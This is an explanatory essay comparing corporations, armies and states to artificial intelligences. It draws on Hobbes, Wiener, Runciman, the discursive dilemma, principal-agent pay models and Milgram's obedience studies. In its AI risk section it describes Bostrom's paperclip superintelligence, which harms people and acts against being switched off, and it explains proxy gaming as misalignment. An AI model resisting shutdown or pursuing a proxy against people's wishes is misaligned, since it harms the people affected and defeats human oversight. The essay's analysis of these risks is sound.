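# Corporations and militaries as machine intelligences, and what the comparison implies about AI risk

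## The claim and where it comes from

Large organisations such as corporations, armies and state agencies resemble thinking machines in that they take in information, make decisions and act on them, and continue to do so as the people inside them come and go. Some writers claim only this resemblance. Others claim that corporations, militaries and states already are artificial intelligences, made of people and paperwork instead of circuits, and that humanity has lived among them for centuries. This stronger claim is now part of the debate over AI risk, the harm that very capable artificial intelligence (AI) might do. If the claim is right, people can learn how some powerful artificial minds have behaved by reading history.

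*The AIs are already among us*, an essay in the newsletter The Wolf Report, bluntly classes governments, militaries and corporations as artificial superintelligences, smarter than any human being. It treats their human "component parts" as "a design detail".

Stated more carefully, the claim is that an organisation learns about its surroundings through its members and instruments. It decides what to do through procedures that no single member carries out from start to finish, and it can pursue goals that no member holds. Its members, from clerks and soldiers to chief executives and generals, do the labour and most of the thinking, but they do it for the organisation's goals, and the organisation can replace those who refuse.

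That is three claims, and it helps to pull them apart:

1. Organisations are intelligent. They solve problems and make plans, and at some tasks they do better than any individual could.
2. Organisations have goals of their own, which differ from the goals of their founders, owners and staff.
3. Members act as the organisation's agents. At work they carry out its goals in place of their own.

People who make the comparison usually assert all three claims together, but any of them can be true where the others are false. David Runciman, a Cambridge professor of politics, gives examples in *The Handover* (2023), his history of states and corporations. Mathematicians who pool their insights on a hard problem form an intelligent group, but the group need not want anything that its members don't. Labourers whom an overseer treats as building material serve the overseer's goal rather than their own,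 and the gang as a whole neither thinks nor wants anything. One could add a failing department that defends its budget year after year but shows no sign of intelligence. Philosophers call an organisation a "group agent" if the first two claims are both true of it, meaning that it forms judgements and goals and acts on them as a unit, in a way not reducible to any one member's.

The claim about goals most needs an argument, and *The UFAI among us* (the initials stand for "unfriendly AI") offers a neat one. Joe works for Apple and wants more money for himself. If employees like Joe were steering the company towards their own ends, Apple would give its money to them. Instead, Apple seems to pursue more money for Apple. The company's goal therefore has the same form as Joe's but a different beneficiary, and Joe can't have put it there deliberately. One commenter replied that "make money for Apple"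 is only a roundabout way of describing making money for Apple's shareholders, who are human. The reply seems right as far as it goes. The argument shows that the company's goal isn't its employees' goal, but not that it belongs to no one.

### Two meanings of "agent"

The word "agent" is confusing here because the comparison relies on two of its meanings. In law and economics, an agent is someone, such as a solicitor, who acts on behalf of another person or body, the principal, whose interests may differ from the agent's own. In philosophy and computer science, an agent is a system, such as a fox or a chess program, that pursues goals by acting on the world. An "AI agent" is an agent in the second sense: an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, often over many steps.

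Consider a clerk at an insurance company. A claim arrives two days after the deadline, from a man who spent the previous fortnight in hospital. Company policy is to refuse late claims. The clerk thinks the policy is harsh, and she refuses the claim. In doing so she is the company's agent in the lawyer's sense, since she acts for it and with its authority. Now suppose the man complains that the company is just protecting its money. He is treating the company as an agent in the philosopher's sense, a thing with a goal. (The clerk is an agent in that sense too. She has aims of her own, and one of them is to keep her job.)

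The comparison works only if the company pursues something and the clerk acts for it. The second condition doesn't establish the first. An executor, for example, acts for a dead man, who no longer pursues anything. The clerk may do what her manager wants, and her manager may do what the board wants, so that the chain ends with a few people who have ordinary human aims. The claim that it ends with the company itself needs a further argument.

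The clerk also had a choice. She could have stamped the form with an earlier date or pleaded for an exception. Her discretion to depart from a rule, soften it or refuse to apply it varies a great deal between workplaces. In his talk *Emergences*, the computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis (2019) said that this discretion was shrinking. Employees could once decide not to apply a policy that made no sense or wasn't kind. Now that companies have coded their policies into machines, he said, employees often can't solve a customer's problem even if they want to. If the insurer's software rejects late claims automatically, the clerk's opinion of the policy no longer makes any difference to the man from the hospital. Members of an organization therefore act as agents to varying degrees, and the degree can change.

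### From Hobbes to Runciman

The idea is much older than the computer. In 1651, just after the English Civil War, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* by arguing that a watch, which moves itself by springs and wheels, can be said to have an artificial life. If people can make an artificial animal, he reasoned, they can also make an artificial man. That man is the state, which is bigger and stronger than the people who built it for their protection. Sovereignty is its soul, magistrates and other officers are its joints, counsellors are its memory, and laws are its artificial reason and will. Reward and punishment are its nerves, because they move every joint and member to do its duty. On this picture, an officer doesn't need to share the state's purposes as long as the state can reward and punish him.

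The book also contains the legal sense of "agent". In a later chapter Hobbes defined an artificial person as one whose words and actions represent those of somebody else, as an actor's mask represents a character. His state is therefore both a thing that moves and a thing that represents people, and much of the later confusion comes from treating the two as the same.

Three centuries later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, made the comparison with real computing machines in mind. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised in 1954), he discussed machines that might play chess and, before long, plan wars. He worried that people would get what they asked for, as in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for a hundred pounds and receives it as consolation for his son's death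 at the factory. Wiener warned that a decision-making machine that cannot learn will follow requests just as literally, and that one that can learn will not necessarily decide as we would have.

Wiener then extended the warning to "machines of flesh and blood", and named bureaus, vast laboratories, armies and corporations. The fear of a machine that does the wrong thing very well and the comparison between machines and organisations appear within two pages of each other in a 1950s book. Later writers tend to omit that Wiener meant only organisations that use people "as cogs and levers and rods" and not "in their full right as responsible human beings". An organisation whose members keep their responsibility would presumably not be a machine in his sense, or would be less of one.

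Hillis took up the theme in 2019 and dropped the condition. He argued that people fear AI will become extremely powerful and develop goals of its own, and that this is already happening, because corporations and nation states are such intelligences. They far exceed individuals in some respects and fall well short of them in others. Their goals are emergent, meaning they arise from the interaction of many parts without anyone having chosen them. For example, he said Facebook's business model led it to help conspiracy-theory groups form, though nobody at the company decided that it should. He also stressed that modern organisations are hybrids of people and information technology ("hybrid superintelligences"), and that the technology lets them hold together at sizes that used to make them fall apart. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected from the floor that the East India Company had managed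 well. He added that it had done so using its own information technology, in the form of uniform schooling in writing and arithmetic, which made clerks interchangeable.

Hillis also gave a general argument that no individual can control these systems. He appealed to Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics, which he took to mean that you can control something only if you have at least as many states as it does. A large corporation has far more possible states than any one person, so he concluded that nobody controls it. The argument proves too much, because it would also rule out thermostats. A simple thermostat has two states and the air in a room has more than anyone could count, but the thermostat can still control the temperature because that is the only thing it has to control. Similarly, a chief executive who can't direct everything that happens in a company may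 still be able to close a factory.

Runciman gives the idea its fullest historical treatment. He argues that states and corporations are superhuman machines that people built for their own convenience. He calls their spread "the First Singularity" because it transformed human life so thoroughly. Futurists use "the Singularity" for a coming moment when advances in machines remake the human condition. In his view, modern states and corporations are machine-like because people can copy them from place to place and because they work regardless of who staffs them. He doesn't count ancient Rome as a robot.

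Runciman also concedes something that others in this tradition avoid conceding, which is that Hobbes's state is not an AI, because Hobbes never credited it with any intelligence of its own. Hobbes thought that groups tended to be stupider than the people in them, and he wanted a state that would function even with a fool in charge. Such a state has "superagency", meaning that it acts on a scale no individual can reach. In effect, Runciman gives up the claim that organisations are especially intelligent but keeps the claim that they act in their own right. This may well be the more defensible position, since an organisation doesn't have to be clever to start a war.

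### The vocabulary of AI risk

Researchers now use technical terms to describe Wiener's worry about machines that follow instructions too literally. An optimiser is a system that searches among possible actions or designs for those that score highest on some objective, as a route planner does when it compares roads to find the shortest journey. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what someone wants. For example, the insurance company's managers may want contented customers but find contentment hard to measure, so they reward clerks for the number of claims they close each day. Clerks can then meet the target by quickly refusing claims instead of paying them. Misalignment is the resulting gap between what a system pursues and what the people it is meant to serve want.

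Quiet Babylon's 2013 blog post *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* applies this way of thinking to capitalism as a whole. It speculates, with "about a million caveats", that pursuing profit used to be nearly the same as making people better off, though never identical. In this account, firms at first made money by inventing things that people wanted, and the difference began to show once they had enough power to reshape the world to suit themselves. The post clearly illustrates how a proxy can work well for years and then fail.

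Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, but writers differ on how capable it must be. The mathematician I. J. Good, whom Vernor Vinge quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Jakub Growiec, in *On visions of a good future for humanity* (2026), describes a superintelligence that outclasses entire firms and societies as well as individuals. It is debatable whether a large corporation meets Good's standard, but no existing corporation could meet Growiec's, because it would have to outclass itself. Much of the disagreement over whether organisations are already superintelligences comes from people using different definitions.

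The best-known illustration of misalignment in a superintelligence is the paperclip thought experiment, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. A superintelligence given the sole objective of making as many paperclips as possible starts turning everything within reach, including people, into paperclips and the means of making them. It does this to people because their atoms are useful and because they might try to switch it off, not out of ill will.

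### Four conclusions about AI

The paperclip machine plainly resembles a corporation that maximises profit, but it is much less clear what the resemblance implies, and people have drawn four quite different conclusions from it.

Some people argue that corporations show that a capable system can harm the people around it by pursuing a proxy, even if no one inside intends harm, so we should expect the same from AI, and probably worse. The novelist Charles Stross has argued along these lines. In *I Think, Therefore AI*, Hillis (2015) describes organisations that have outgrown our understanding and control, and says thinking machines will be "like that, only more so".

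Others use the same comparison to dismiss the danger. When Hillis gave his 2019 talk, the psychologist Alison Gopnik answered that people had on average become healthier and safer since industrial corporations and states appeared, and that no principle guarantees a clash between corporate goals and human ones. Hillis replied that the outcome depended on the balance of power, which might now be shifting. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* is more optimistic still, and predicts that a world of superintelligent machine-run corporations would be much like the present one, with cheaper goods and more leisure. These arguments depend heavily on the claim that organisations are intelligent. If organisations are not much cleverer than the people in them, our having survived them is little evidence that we would survive something that is.

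Others dismiss fear of AI as a distraction from corporate power, which they consider the actual danger. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has suggested that technologists who fear AI are really describing their own industry. One commenter on *The UFAI among us* made the opposite complaint, that the comparison draws effort away from a neglected risk and into a political struggle that already occupies millions. The commenter added that people who make the comparison seldom extend it to governments or religions.

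A third group concludes that the danger is manageable. Organisations do serve us, if imperfectly, and Hillis noted in 2015 that without them we could not feed the world's population. By 2019 he was proposing that people who worry about hypothetical machines should first work out how to control corporations, which "ought to be an easier job". The lessons might then carry over to AI, depending on what has restrained organisations so far. If it is laws and courts, something similar may work for AI, but if it is clerks who bend the rules and soldiers who refuse to fire, an organisation that runs on software has lost that restraint.

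The last conclusion is that the danger lies in who holds power. Wiener held a version of this view. A Dominican friar named Dubarle had imagined a *machine à gouverner* that would govern a state. Wiener feared that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use such a machine to increase their control over everyone else, not that the machine itself would seize control. Runciman thinks the contest to watch is between states and corporations over who will control the new machines, though all three might come to terms and leave human beings out. People who fear that a few will control an economy or a state without needing the consent or labour of the rest rely most on the claim about members. Hobbes's artificial man could move only because his joints were people, whom the sovereign had to reward or frighten into doing their duty.

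## How an organisation reaches decisions its members did not make

Suppose a firm sells electric heaters, and one evening a heater scorches a customer's carpet while her baby sleeps a few feet away. She rings the company and talks for ten minutes. The call handler uses an on-screen menu to record the model number, "overheating", "property damage: yes" and "injury: no". A company rule requires engineers to investigate any model with more than twenty overheating complaints in a quarter, and this is the twenty-first. An engineer tests some returned heaters and writes four pages. Her manager cuts them to a paragraph, and the directors receive a table with an amber mark beside the model. They discuss it for fifteen minutes. Their decision then passes back down the company, becoming more specific at each stage, until a warehouse worker reads on his screen that he should move forty pallets to a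 locked bay.

The directors never heard about the baby, the man in the warehouse never heard about the carpet, and quite possibly nobody in the firm could describe all the steps that connected the two.

In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), the former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig argues that bureaucracies, markets and computers all reduce the world to narrow, standard inputs (entries on a form, prices, bits) and then look for patterns in them. This lets them process far more information than one mind could, and quickly, but they lose whatever the inputs don't capture. Danzig thinks this explains why people get so angry with automated telephone menus. In his view, callers are really upset that the system can't understand them, though they complain that it is confusing.

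He also distinguishes finding a pattern from knowing its cause. Johannes Kepler spent years establishing that planets move in ellipses and had no idea why they did. Isaac Newton supplied the reason some decades later. Danzig puts the lower levels of a bureaucracy on Kepler's side, since the call handler matches a case to a category and applies the rule for it, but he allows that senior staff can add an understanding of causes. (He said in 2022 that machines had no such understanding either. That part has dated, but his account of bureaucracies doesn't depend on it.)

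Markets combine information without senior staff. The price of a heater reflects what thousands of buyers and sellers know or guess, and it can fall without anyone knowing why. A tax office requires people to fill in a return, whereas people in a market reveal what a thing is worth to them by offering to buy or sell it, because they hope to gain from the trade. States have even altered the world to make it easier to record. Danzig cites *Seeing Like a State*, James Scott's 1998 study of how governments standardised surnames, weights and measures, and land registers so that officials could keep track of their subjects.

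Danzig observes that people call something intelligent when it takes in information, processes it in some opaque way and puts out something more valuable. The heater firm easily meets this definition. So does a market, which he calls, in a borrowed phrase, "mindless and purposeless", so a system can be intelligent in this sense without pursuing any goal. The opacity requirement is also awkward, because the firm would count as less intelligent once someone explained its workings well enough. Danzig more or less accepts this, since he thinks intelligence depends on who is judging it. But then calling an organisation intelligent tells us very little about what it can do.

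### Premises from elsewhere

Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist who later helped to found AI research, gave a more precise account in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). He treated a decision as a conclusion drawn from premises, some about facts and some about values. An organisation can shape what its members decide by supplying the premises, even if it leaves them to draw their own conclusions.

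The engineer's tests suggest that about one heater in 25,000 will overheat badly. The company's limit is one in 30,000, so she refers the model upwards. Her reasoning is correct, but she didn't choose the limit. A committee set it six years ago for a different product, and if it had settled on one in 20,000, the directors would never have heard of this heater. The committee didn't decide to refer the heater, which didn't exist yet, and the engineer decided only in the sense that she compared her result with the committee's limit.

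Herbert Simon thought that a scientific description of an organisation should list the decisions each person makes and the influences on each decision. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) quotes this passage and another in which he calls an organisation's behaviour "a complex network of decisional processes". The network exists to influence the people who do the physical work. In his 1946 essay *The Proverbs of Administration*, Simon wrote that a subordinate accepts authority whenever he lets someone else's decision guide his behaviour, whatever he thinks of its merits. A worker told to move pallets may therefore accept authority even if he thinks the instruction is absurd. Whether he does so for pay or out of habit or fear is a separate question.

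In Simon's theory, as TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of* summarises it, people near the top of an organisation mostly decide what to aim for, and people lower down mostly decide how to achieve it. Each goal is a means to the goal above it and an end for the level below. People can test a means by experience, but they can settle an end only by agreement or somebody's say-so.

This division is too simple. Whoever designed the call handler's menu left out "child present", and so made a judgement about what matters, probably without noticing and far from the boardroom. The directors then chose the firm's ends using information that this judgement had already filtered.

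Still, in everything described so far, individual people make all the decisions. They rely on premises supplied by others, and the result may surprise them, but we need not say that the firm itself judged anything. To say that, we would want a case in which the firm's judgement differs from the individual judgements of the people who produced it.

### A board that contradicts itself

The heater firm has three directors and a policy: it recalls a product if the product is defective and the defect is dangerous, and not otherwise. Amara thinks both conditions hold. Ben thinks the thermostat does stick, but that a fuse will cut the power before anything burns. Carol thinks that a sticking thermostat could burn a house down, but that these thermostats work perfectly well and the customers had draped washing over them. (She can therefore answer yes to the second question, taken as a question about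 the alleged fault, and no to the first.)

| | Defective? | Dangerous? | Recall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carol | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director's views are consistent. But if the board decides every question by majority vote, it will conclude that the heater is defective, that the defect is dangerous and that there should be no recall, which contradicts its own policy.

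Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges, where a majority might find that a contract was valid, a majority that the defendant broke it, and a majority that he wasn't liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, showed that it can affect any group that has to judge connected questions, and called it a discursive dilemma. Suppose a company's policy is to recall its heaters if two conditions are met, and a majority of its three directors thinks each condition is met, but only one director thinks both are. If the board votes only on the recall, it rejects it, and the directors can't give a regulator a reason that a majority of them accepts. If it votes only on the two conditions and lets the policy settle the rest, the firm recalls the heaters against the judgement of two of the three directors.

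One might hope that a cleverer voting rule would avoid the choice. List and Pettit proved that none does, if the rule has to meet three conditions:

- *Universal domain.* The rule works for every possible combination of members' views, as long as each member's own views are rational.
- *Anonymity.* It makes no difference which member holds which views.
- *Systematicity.* The group's judgement on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

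They also require the group's judgements to be as rational as its members'. For each proposition, the group must accept either it or its negation (completeness) but never both (consistency), and it must accept whatever follows logically from what it accepts (deductive closure). The theorem is that no rule can meet all these conditions for a group of two or more people who must judge two independent propositions and their conjunction.

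The heater board shows why. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the board accepts a statement can depend only on how many members support it. "The heater is defective", "The defect is dangerous" and "Those two claims are not both true" each have two supporters, with Ben and Carol supporting the last. Any permitted rule must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. If the board accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept that the heater is both defective and dangerous, even though it has rejected each of those claims. The result is the same whether the rule requires a bare majority, two-thirds or unanimity. The published proof covers groups of every size.

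A board that answers every question consistently must therefore sometimes hold a judgement that most of its members reject. Only four sets of answers fit the policy: the heater is both defective and dangerous and is recalled, or it is only defective, only dangerous or neither, and is not recalled. Each of the four contradicts the majority on at least one question, so the directors can choose only which majority views to overrule.

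List and Pettit acknowledge that a group can escape the discursive dilemma by giving up one of the requirements. Its members may talk until their views converge enough that they could line up from left to right so that, on every question, those who say yes all stand on one side of those who say no. Majority voting then yields the views of the person in the middle, provided that the number of members is odd. Or the group may refuse to judge anything without unanimous support, though it will then seldom get anything done. Or it may let one person decide, as when a chief executive settles every question and the company's judgements are simply hers.

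The remaining practical option is to give some questions priority, as the board does if it votes on the two conditions and lets the results decide the recall. The result can be stranger than in the heater case, where Amara at least agreed with the outcome. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do this only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three think the sacrifice would be a mistake. But each condition has a majority of two to one, so if they vote on the conditions, the company makes the sacrifice anyway.

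Three people in a room would probably not go through with this, because they would notice and somebody would reopen the question of whether the guard works. List and Pettit allow for this, since a group can restore consistency by giving up a premise instead of the conclusion. People in a large organisation are less likely to notice because, as Simon argued, the premises come from different places. Engineers certify the defect, a safety office classifies the hazard, and company policy determines what follows, perhaps without anyone voting on the conclusion. The premises may also be set at different times. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a political party announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will spend more on defence, both by majority vote. When it considers the rest of its budget in September, it must either accept what follows from those announcements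 or take one of them back. All these cases are invented, so they prove that the gap between a group and its members is possible, but not that it is common.

### Whether the company decides anything

Two decades earlier, the philosopher Peter French had used organisation charts, rather than votes, to argue that corporations have intentions. In "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979), he pointed out that every corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of positions and powers and rules for recognising when a decision counts as the company's own. His example was Gulf Oil's decision to join a uranium cartel. The executives who vote for it may have private reasons, such as ambition or a wish to get home. The decision structure turns their votes into an act of Gulf's, done for Gulf's reasons, which are found in its policies and in the reports that went up to the board.

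The uranium cartel was real, and according to Time's *The Uranium Cartel's Fallout*, the lawsuits that followed raised the question of whether Gulf had joined willingly or, as the company protested, because the Canadian government had forced it to. That question is about Gulf as a company, and describing how one executive felt would be an odd way to answer it.

Critics of French replied that the chart doesn't show how companies really make decisions. Two managers may settle a matter over lunch and have the board approve it afterwards. The chart may also pick out the wrong group. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and cut emissions during the test. The people behind the scheme may well have formed a group with a plan, but it doesn't follow that the group was Volkswagen, most of whose hundreds of thousands of employees knew nothing about it.

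A more sweeping objection is that only individuals act. On this view, "the company wants to avoid a recall" is shorthand for a claim about its directors, managers or shareholders. The sociologist Max Weber, on whom Danzig relies for his picture of the obedient official, denied that there is a collective personality that acts. The objection is also moral. If the company made the decision, perhaps no individual has to answer for it, which may suit the executives.

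Functionalists have a good reply, because they hold that what makes something a belief or a goal is the job it does, not what it is made of. A belief, roughly, is a state that evidence tends to produce and that guides action in light of some goal. The heater firm's recorded verdict that the heater is defective does this job. Tests led to the verdict, and because of it the warehouse stops shipping and the lawyers settle claims. It will still be in force after all three directors have retired. None of this requires an extra mind beyond those of the people in the firm. *Real Entity Theory Without Metaphysics* (2025), a paper on company law, takes a similarly modest view, treating firms as real social entities that have their own structures but act through human beings. It separates the firm from the corporation, which is a legal vehicle. A shell company with a registration number and no staff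 is only a legal vehicle, so it is a poor candidate for an agent.

The discursive dilemma strengthens this reply because it shows that "the company judges" can't always be shorthand for "most members judge". In the case of the electrocution guard, no member makes the judgment that the company does. The individualist can offer a longer translation, which is that the workers voted a certain way on three conditions, had agreed to let those votes settle the matter, and will now go along with the result. That is all true, and the functionalist would accept it. The two sides therefore hardly disagree about the facts, and mostly differ over which description is more useful. The firm's recorded verdict is a better guide than Carol's opinion of thermostats to whether it will ship heaters tomorrow, but knowing the directors may be more useful for predicting whether that verdict will survive a terrible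 quarter.

This argument doesn't imply that companies are conscious. A chess program pursues checkmate, but few people think it feels anything. Hillis, who is convinced that corporations have goals of their own, thinks they are "probably not conscious", though he adds that if there were a conscious one inside Google, he would have no way to perceive it. Some functionalists define consciousness, like goals, by the role a state plays, so they can't dismiss the possibility as quickly. But if a firm refuses a recall and a customer's house burns down as a result, the customer is harmed just as much whether or not the firm is conscious.

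So a group's judgements can provably differ from those of its members. The proof does not show that the group has a stable goal. The heater board might let its votes on the conditions decide in March and its votes on the conclusion decide in April, and over time accumulate judgements that nobody shares and that serve no common aim. The proof also does not show that the group is cleverer than its members, which depends on how well organisations pool what their members know. If Ben is right about the fuse, the recall is a waste of money, and he and Carol were right to oppose it, though Carol did so for the wrong reason. The argument also assumes that Ben and Carol will sign the recall notice after being overruled, and that the man in the warehouse will move the pallets.

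## How people come to act for the organisation

The man in the warehouse presumably moves the pallets because the heater firm pays him. Economists have worked out in some detail what pay can and can't do, using a model in which the worker has no interest in what the firm makes.

### Pay and promotion

In the principal-agent model, an agent does a job for a principal, and the effort costs the agent something in tiredness or lost time. The principal can't observe the effort, only a result that also depends on luck. The simplest contract to study is a linear wage:

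wage = β + αx

Here x is measured output, β is fixed pay and α is the pay per unit of output. The agent keeps working until the effort of producing one more unit would outweigh α.

Suppose a saleswoman earns the firm £40 on each heater, before her pay, and each heater she sells in a week is £1 more trouble than the one before. At a rate of £10 she sells about ten, and at £20 about twenty. A rate of £40 would make her try as hard as if she owned the business, but her income would then swing wildly with the weather. The best rate balances effort against this risk, as Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, explains. If a unit is worth p to the principal, that rate is

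α = p / (1 + rσ²c″)

where r measures how much the agent dislikes risk, σ² is the variance that luck adds to output, and c″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more costly. Let r be 0.01, let luck typically move her sales by ten heaters a week (so that σ² is 100), and let c″ be 1. The best rate is then £20. She and the firm gain about £400 a week between them, after allowing for her effort and her worry. At £40 they would gain nothing, because the worry would cancel out the extra sales.

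Even with the best possible commission rate, she works about half as hard as an owner would. The commission changes how much she earns from her choices, but it doesn't make her share the firm's goals.

Most jobs also include work that nobody can count, so *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the agent more than one task. For example, a technician might repair heaters and also check them for faults that could start a fire. The firm can count his repairs exactly, but it can't tell how many checks he has done. Each further repair or check costs him £1 for every one of the same kind he has already done that day and 50p for every one of the other kind. He doesn't want anyone's house to burn down, so a check is worth £6 to him even though nobody pays him for it. A repair is worth £12 to the firm, and a check is worth £30.

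| Rate per repair | Repairs | Checks | Worth to the firm | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £6 | 4 | 4 | £168 | £24 |
| £9 | 8 | 2 | £156 | £72 |
| £12 | 12 | 0 | £144 | £144 |

As the rate doubles, his recorded output triples, and the firm pays more for work that is worth less. He cares about fires as much as before, but after twelve repairs even the first check would take effort he values at £6, which is all the check is worth to him. The one-task formula gives the £12 rate because luck doesn't affect the count of repairs, but that rate is wrong here because the formula ignores the checks.

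Holmström and Milgrom had schools in mind, among other places. Critics of paying American teachers by test results had warned that teachers would neglect curiosity and clear writing in favour of whatever the tests covered. Some teachers later cheated. Holmström reports that an investigation in Atlanta found cheating on the 2009 tests in 44 of 56 schools, and held 178 teachers and principals responsible for correcting pupils' answers. Under similar pressure, staff at the bank Wells Fargo opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. In both cases, people were serving themselves rather than their organisation by raising a number that the organisation had chosen.

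This helps explain why most employees receive a fixed wage. In one of the 1991 paper's examples, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how much care he takes. If the job is worthless without care, the best linear contract contains no bonus for punctuality. The proof assumes that people will do a certain amount of work willingly and need persuading only to do more. Up to that point, a builder on a fixed fee doesn't mind how he divides his time, so he will divide it as the homeowner asks. If he were offered any bonus for punctuality, he would put all his effort into finishing on time.

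I wouldn't rely too heavily on a model of a builder, but the worker's indifference seems to be the important part. A heater firm can employ a warehouse worker who doesn't share its goals, as long as he doesn't much mind which pallets he moves during working hours.

Firms protect this indifference with rules. Holmström notes that employees usually have to keep set hours and can't work for anyone else, and he defends much bureaucracy as an alternative to harmful incentive pay. In the American electronics industry, employed salespeople had fixed wages and could sell only their employer's products, while independent sales representatives lived entirely on commission and could also sell other manufacturers' products. Holmström and Milgrom note that people who ran franchised fast-food restaurants paid the chain at most 10% of their sales, while managers of nearly identical chain-owned restaurants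 typically had no explicit incentives.

Salaried staff respond to the hope of promotion, which is a vaguer incentive. They generally know whom they have to impress, and Holmström says even a change in a firm's accounting system can alter their behaviour, because it hints at what management wants. They may act on an instruction that they expect but nobody has given. They may also flatter their superiors and neglect work their superiors can't see, and some firms promote by seniority partly to discourage this.

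### Authority

People also obey when no money depends on it. Between August 1961 and May 1962, the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public for what he called a study of memory, and told them they would be paid just for turning up. An experimenter asked each of them to be a "teacher", testing a "learner" on pairs of words and giving him an electric shock for every mistake. The switches rose in thirty steps to 450 volts. The learner was Milgram's accomplice and the shocks were fake. If a teacher hesitated, the experimenter drew on four set prompts, the first a polite request and the last a statement that the teacher had no choice.

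In the first version, 26 of 40 teachers (65%) went all the way to 450 volts. This is the figure that people remember, but Milgram ran more than twenty versions. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 of them, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% had reached the last switch. The rate varied enormously:

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room, no cries | 26 of 40 |
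| Learner in another room, cries out | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves | 9 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Learner is the teacher's friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Teacher chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |
| Somebody else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |

When teachers could choose the voltage themselves, only one in forty went to the maximum, so a taste for cruelty can't explain why others went that high when the experimenter told them to. They did for the experimenter what they would not have done on their own, as the claim about members requires. But most teachers refused to continue if the experimenter left or if their fellow teachers refused first.

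*Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists have portrayed human nature, argues that Milgram adjusted his procedure until it produced high rates of obedience, then presented the result as a discovery about humanity. That is a good reason not to treat his 65% obedience rate as a fact about people in general. The criticism casts less doubt on the differences between versions of the experiment, though each version had only twenty to forty participants, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

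Psychologists still disagree about why the teachers obeyed. In 1974 Milgram settled on an "agentic state", in which a person sees himself as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feels fully responsible for what he does. Alexander Haslam (a different Haslam) and Stephen Reicher proposed "engaged followership" instead. In their view, teachers obeyed because they identified with science and with the experimenter as its representative, and those who refused identified more with the learner.

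As evidence, Haslam and Reicher asked people to read descriptions of the versions of Milgram's experiment and estimate how far each would lead a teacher to identify with the experimenter or the learner. Obedience had been higher in the versions where the readers expected more identification with the experimenter. But the readers were guessing decades later, and *Shock Treatment*, a paper that favours the theory, acknowledges that Milgram never measured identification. Supporters also note that the polite prompts usually worked, while the only outright order, that the teacher had no choice, always led to refusal. If the teachers had become mere instruments, the order should have worked best.

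Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, defend Milgram. They reply that a polite request from a professor is already a command, and that the last prompt failed because it contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave at any time. They also cite an experiment in which people obeyed just as often when they believed they were helping with a commercial marketing test, which is hard to explain with the theory that people obey out of devotion to science. Direct tests of that theory have given mixed results. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, told participants in an online imitation of Milgram's experiment that they were advancing either neuroscience or social science. Participants persisted longer for neuroscience in the first two studies but not in the third.

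The agentic state has its own difficulty, because when Milgram asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering, the obedient ones gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski answer that people may have blamed themselves only afterwards, which is possible but hard to check.

A more mundane explanation is that the teachers wanted to avoid a confrontation. In versions where a teacher could stop without openly defying the experimenter, about 11% went to the end, compared with about 55% where stopping meant a confrontation. This explanation seems to me the easiest to apply to an office, where an employee who refuses also has to keep working with the same manager. Armies go further and drill recruits until they obey without thinking.

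No ethics committee would now approve Milgram's full experiment. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, therefore stopped 70 adults at 150 volts, when the learner first protests. Burger chose that point because 79% of Milgram's participants who passed it had continued to the end. According to The Psychologist, 70% of Burger's participants were willing to go on, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's. If 79% of those willing to go on had also continued to the end, about 55% of all Burger's participants would have reached 450 volts, but this is an extrapolation because Burger couldn't test beyond 150 volts.

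In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling had an unknown doctor telephone hospital nurses and order an excessive dose of an unfamiliar drug, and 21 of 22 nurses would have given it. When Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the test in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues, only two of 18 were ready to comply. Obedience at work seems to depend a good deal on whether people know enough to object and have someone to ask.

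### Division of work and replacement

Milgram's highest rate of obedience, 37 out of 40, came when the participant only read out the words and somebody else pressed the switches. Most members of large organisations are roughly this far from the final act, or further. The call handler at the heater firm filled in a form and never had to decide whether to leave a dangerous product on sale. Dividing up the work left her conscience intact but gave her little occasion to use it.

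Dividing the work can also solve the technician's problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a firm should group tasks that are easy to measure into one job and those that are hard to measure into another. One technician could then do only repairs, at £12 each, while a salaried colleague did the checks. But neither would see the whole job, so if the checker reports faults that the repairer keeps causing, somebody above them has to make the connection.

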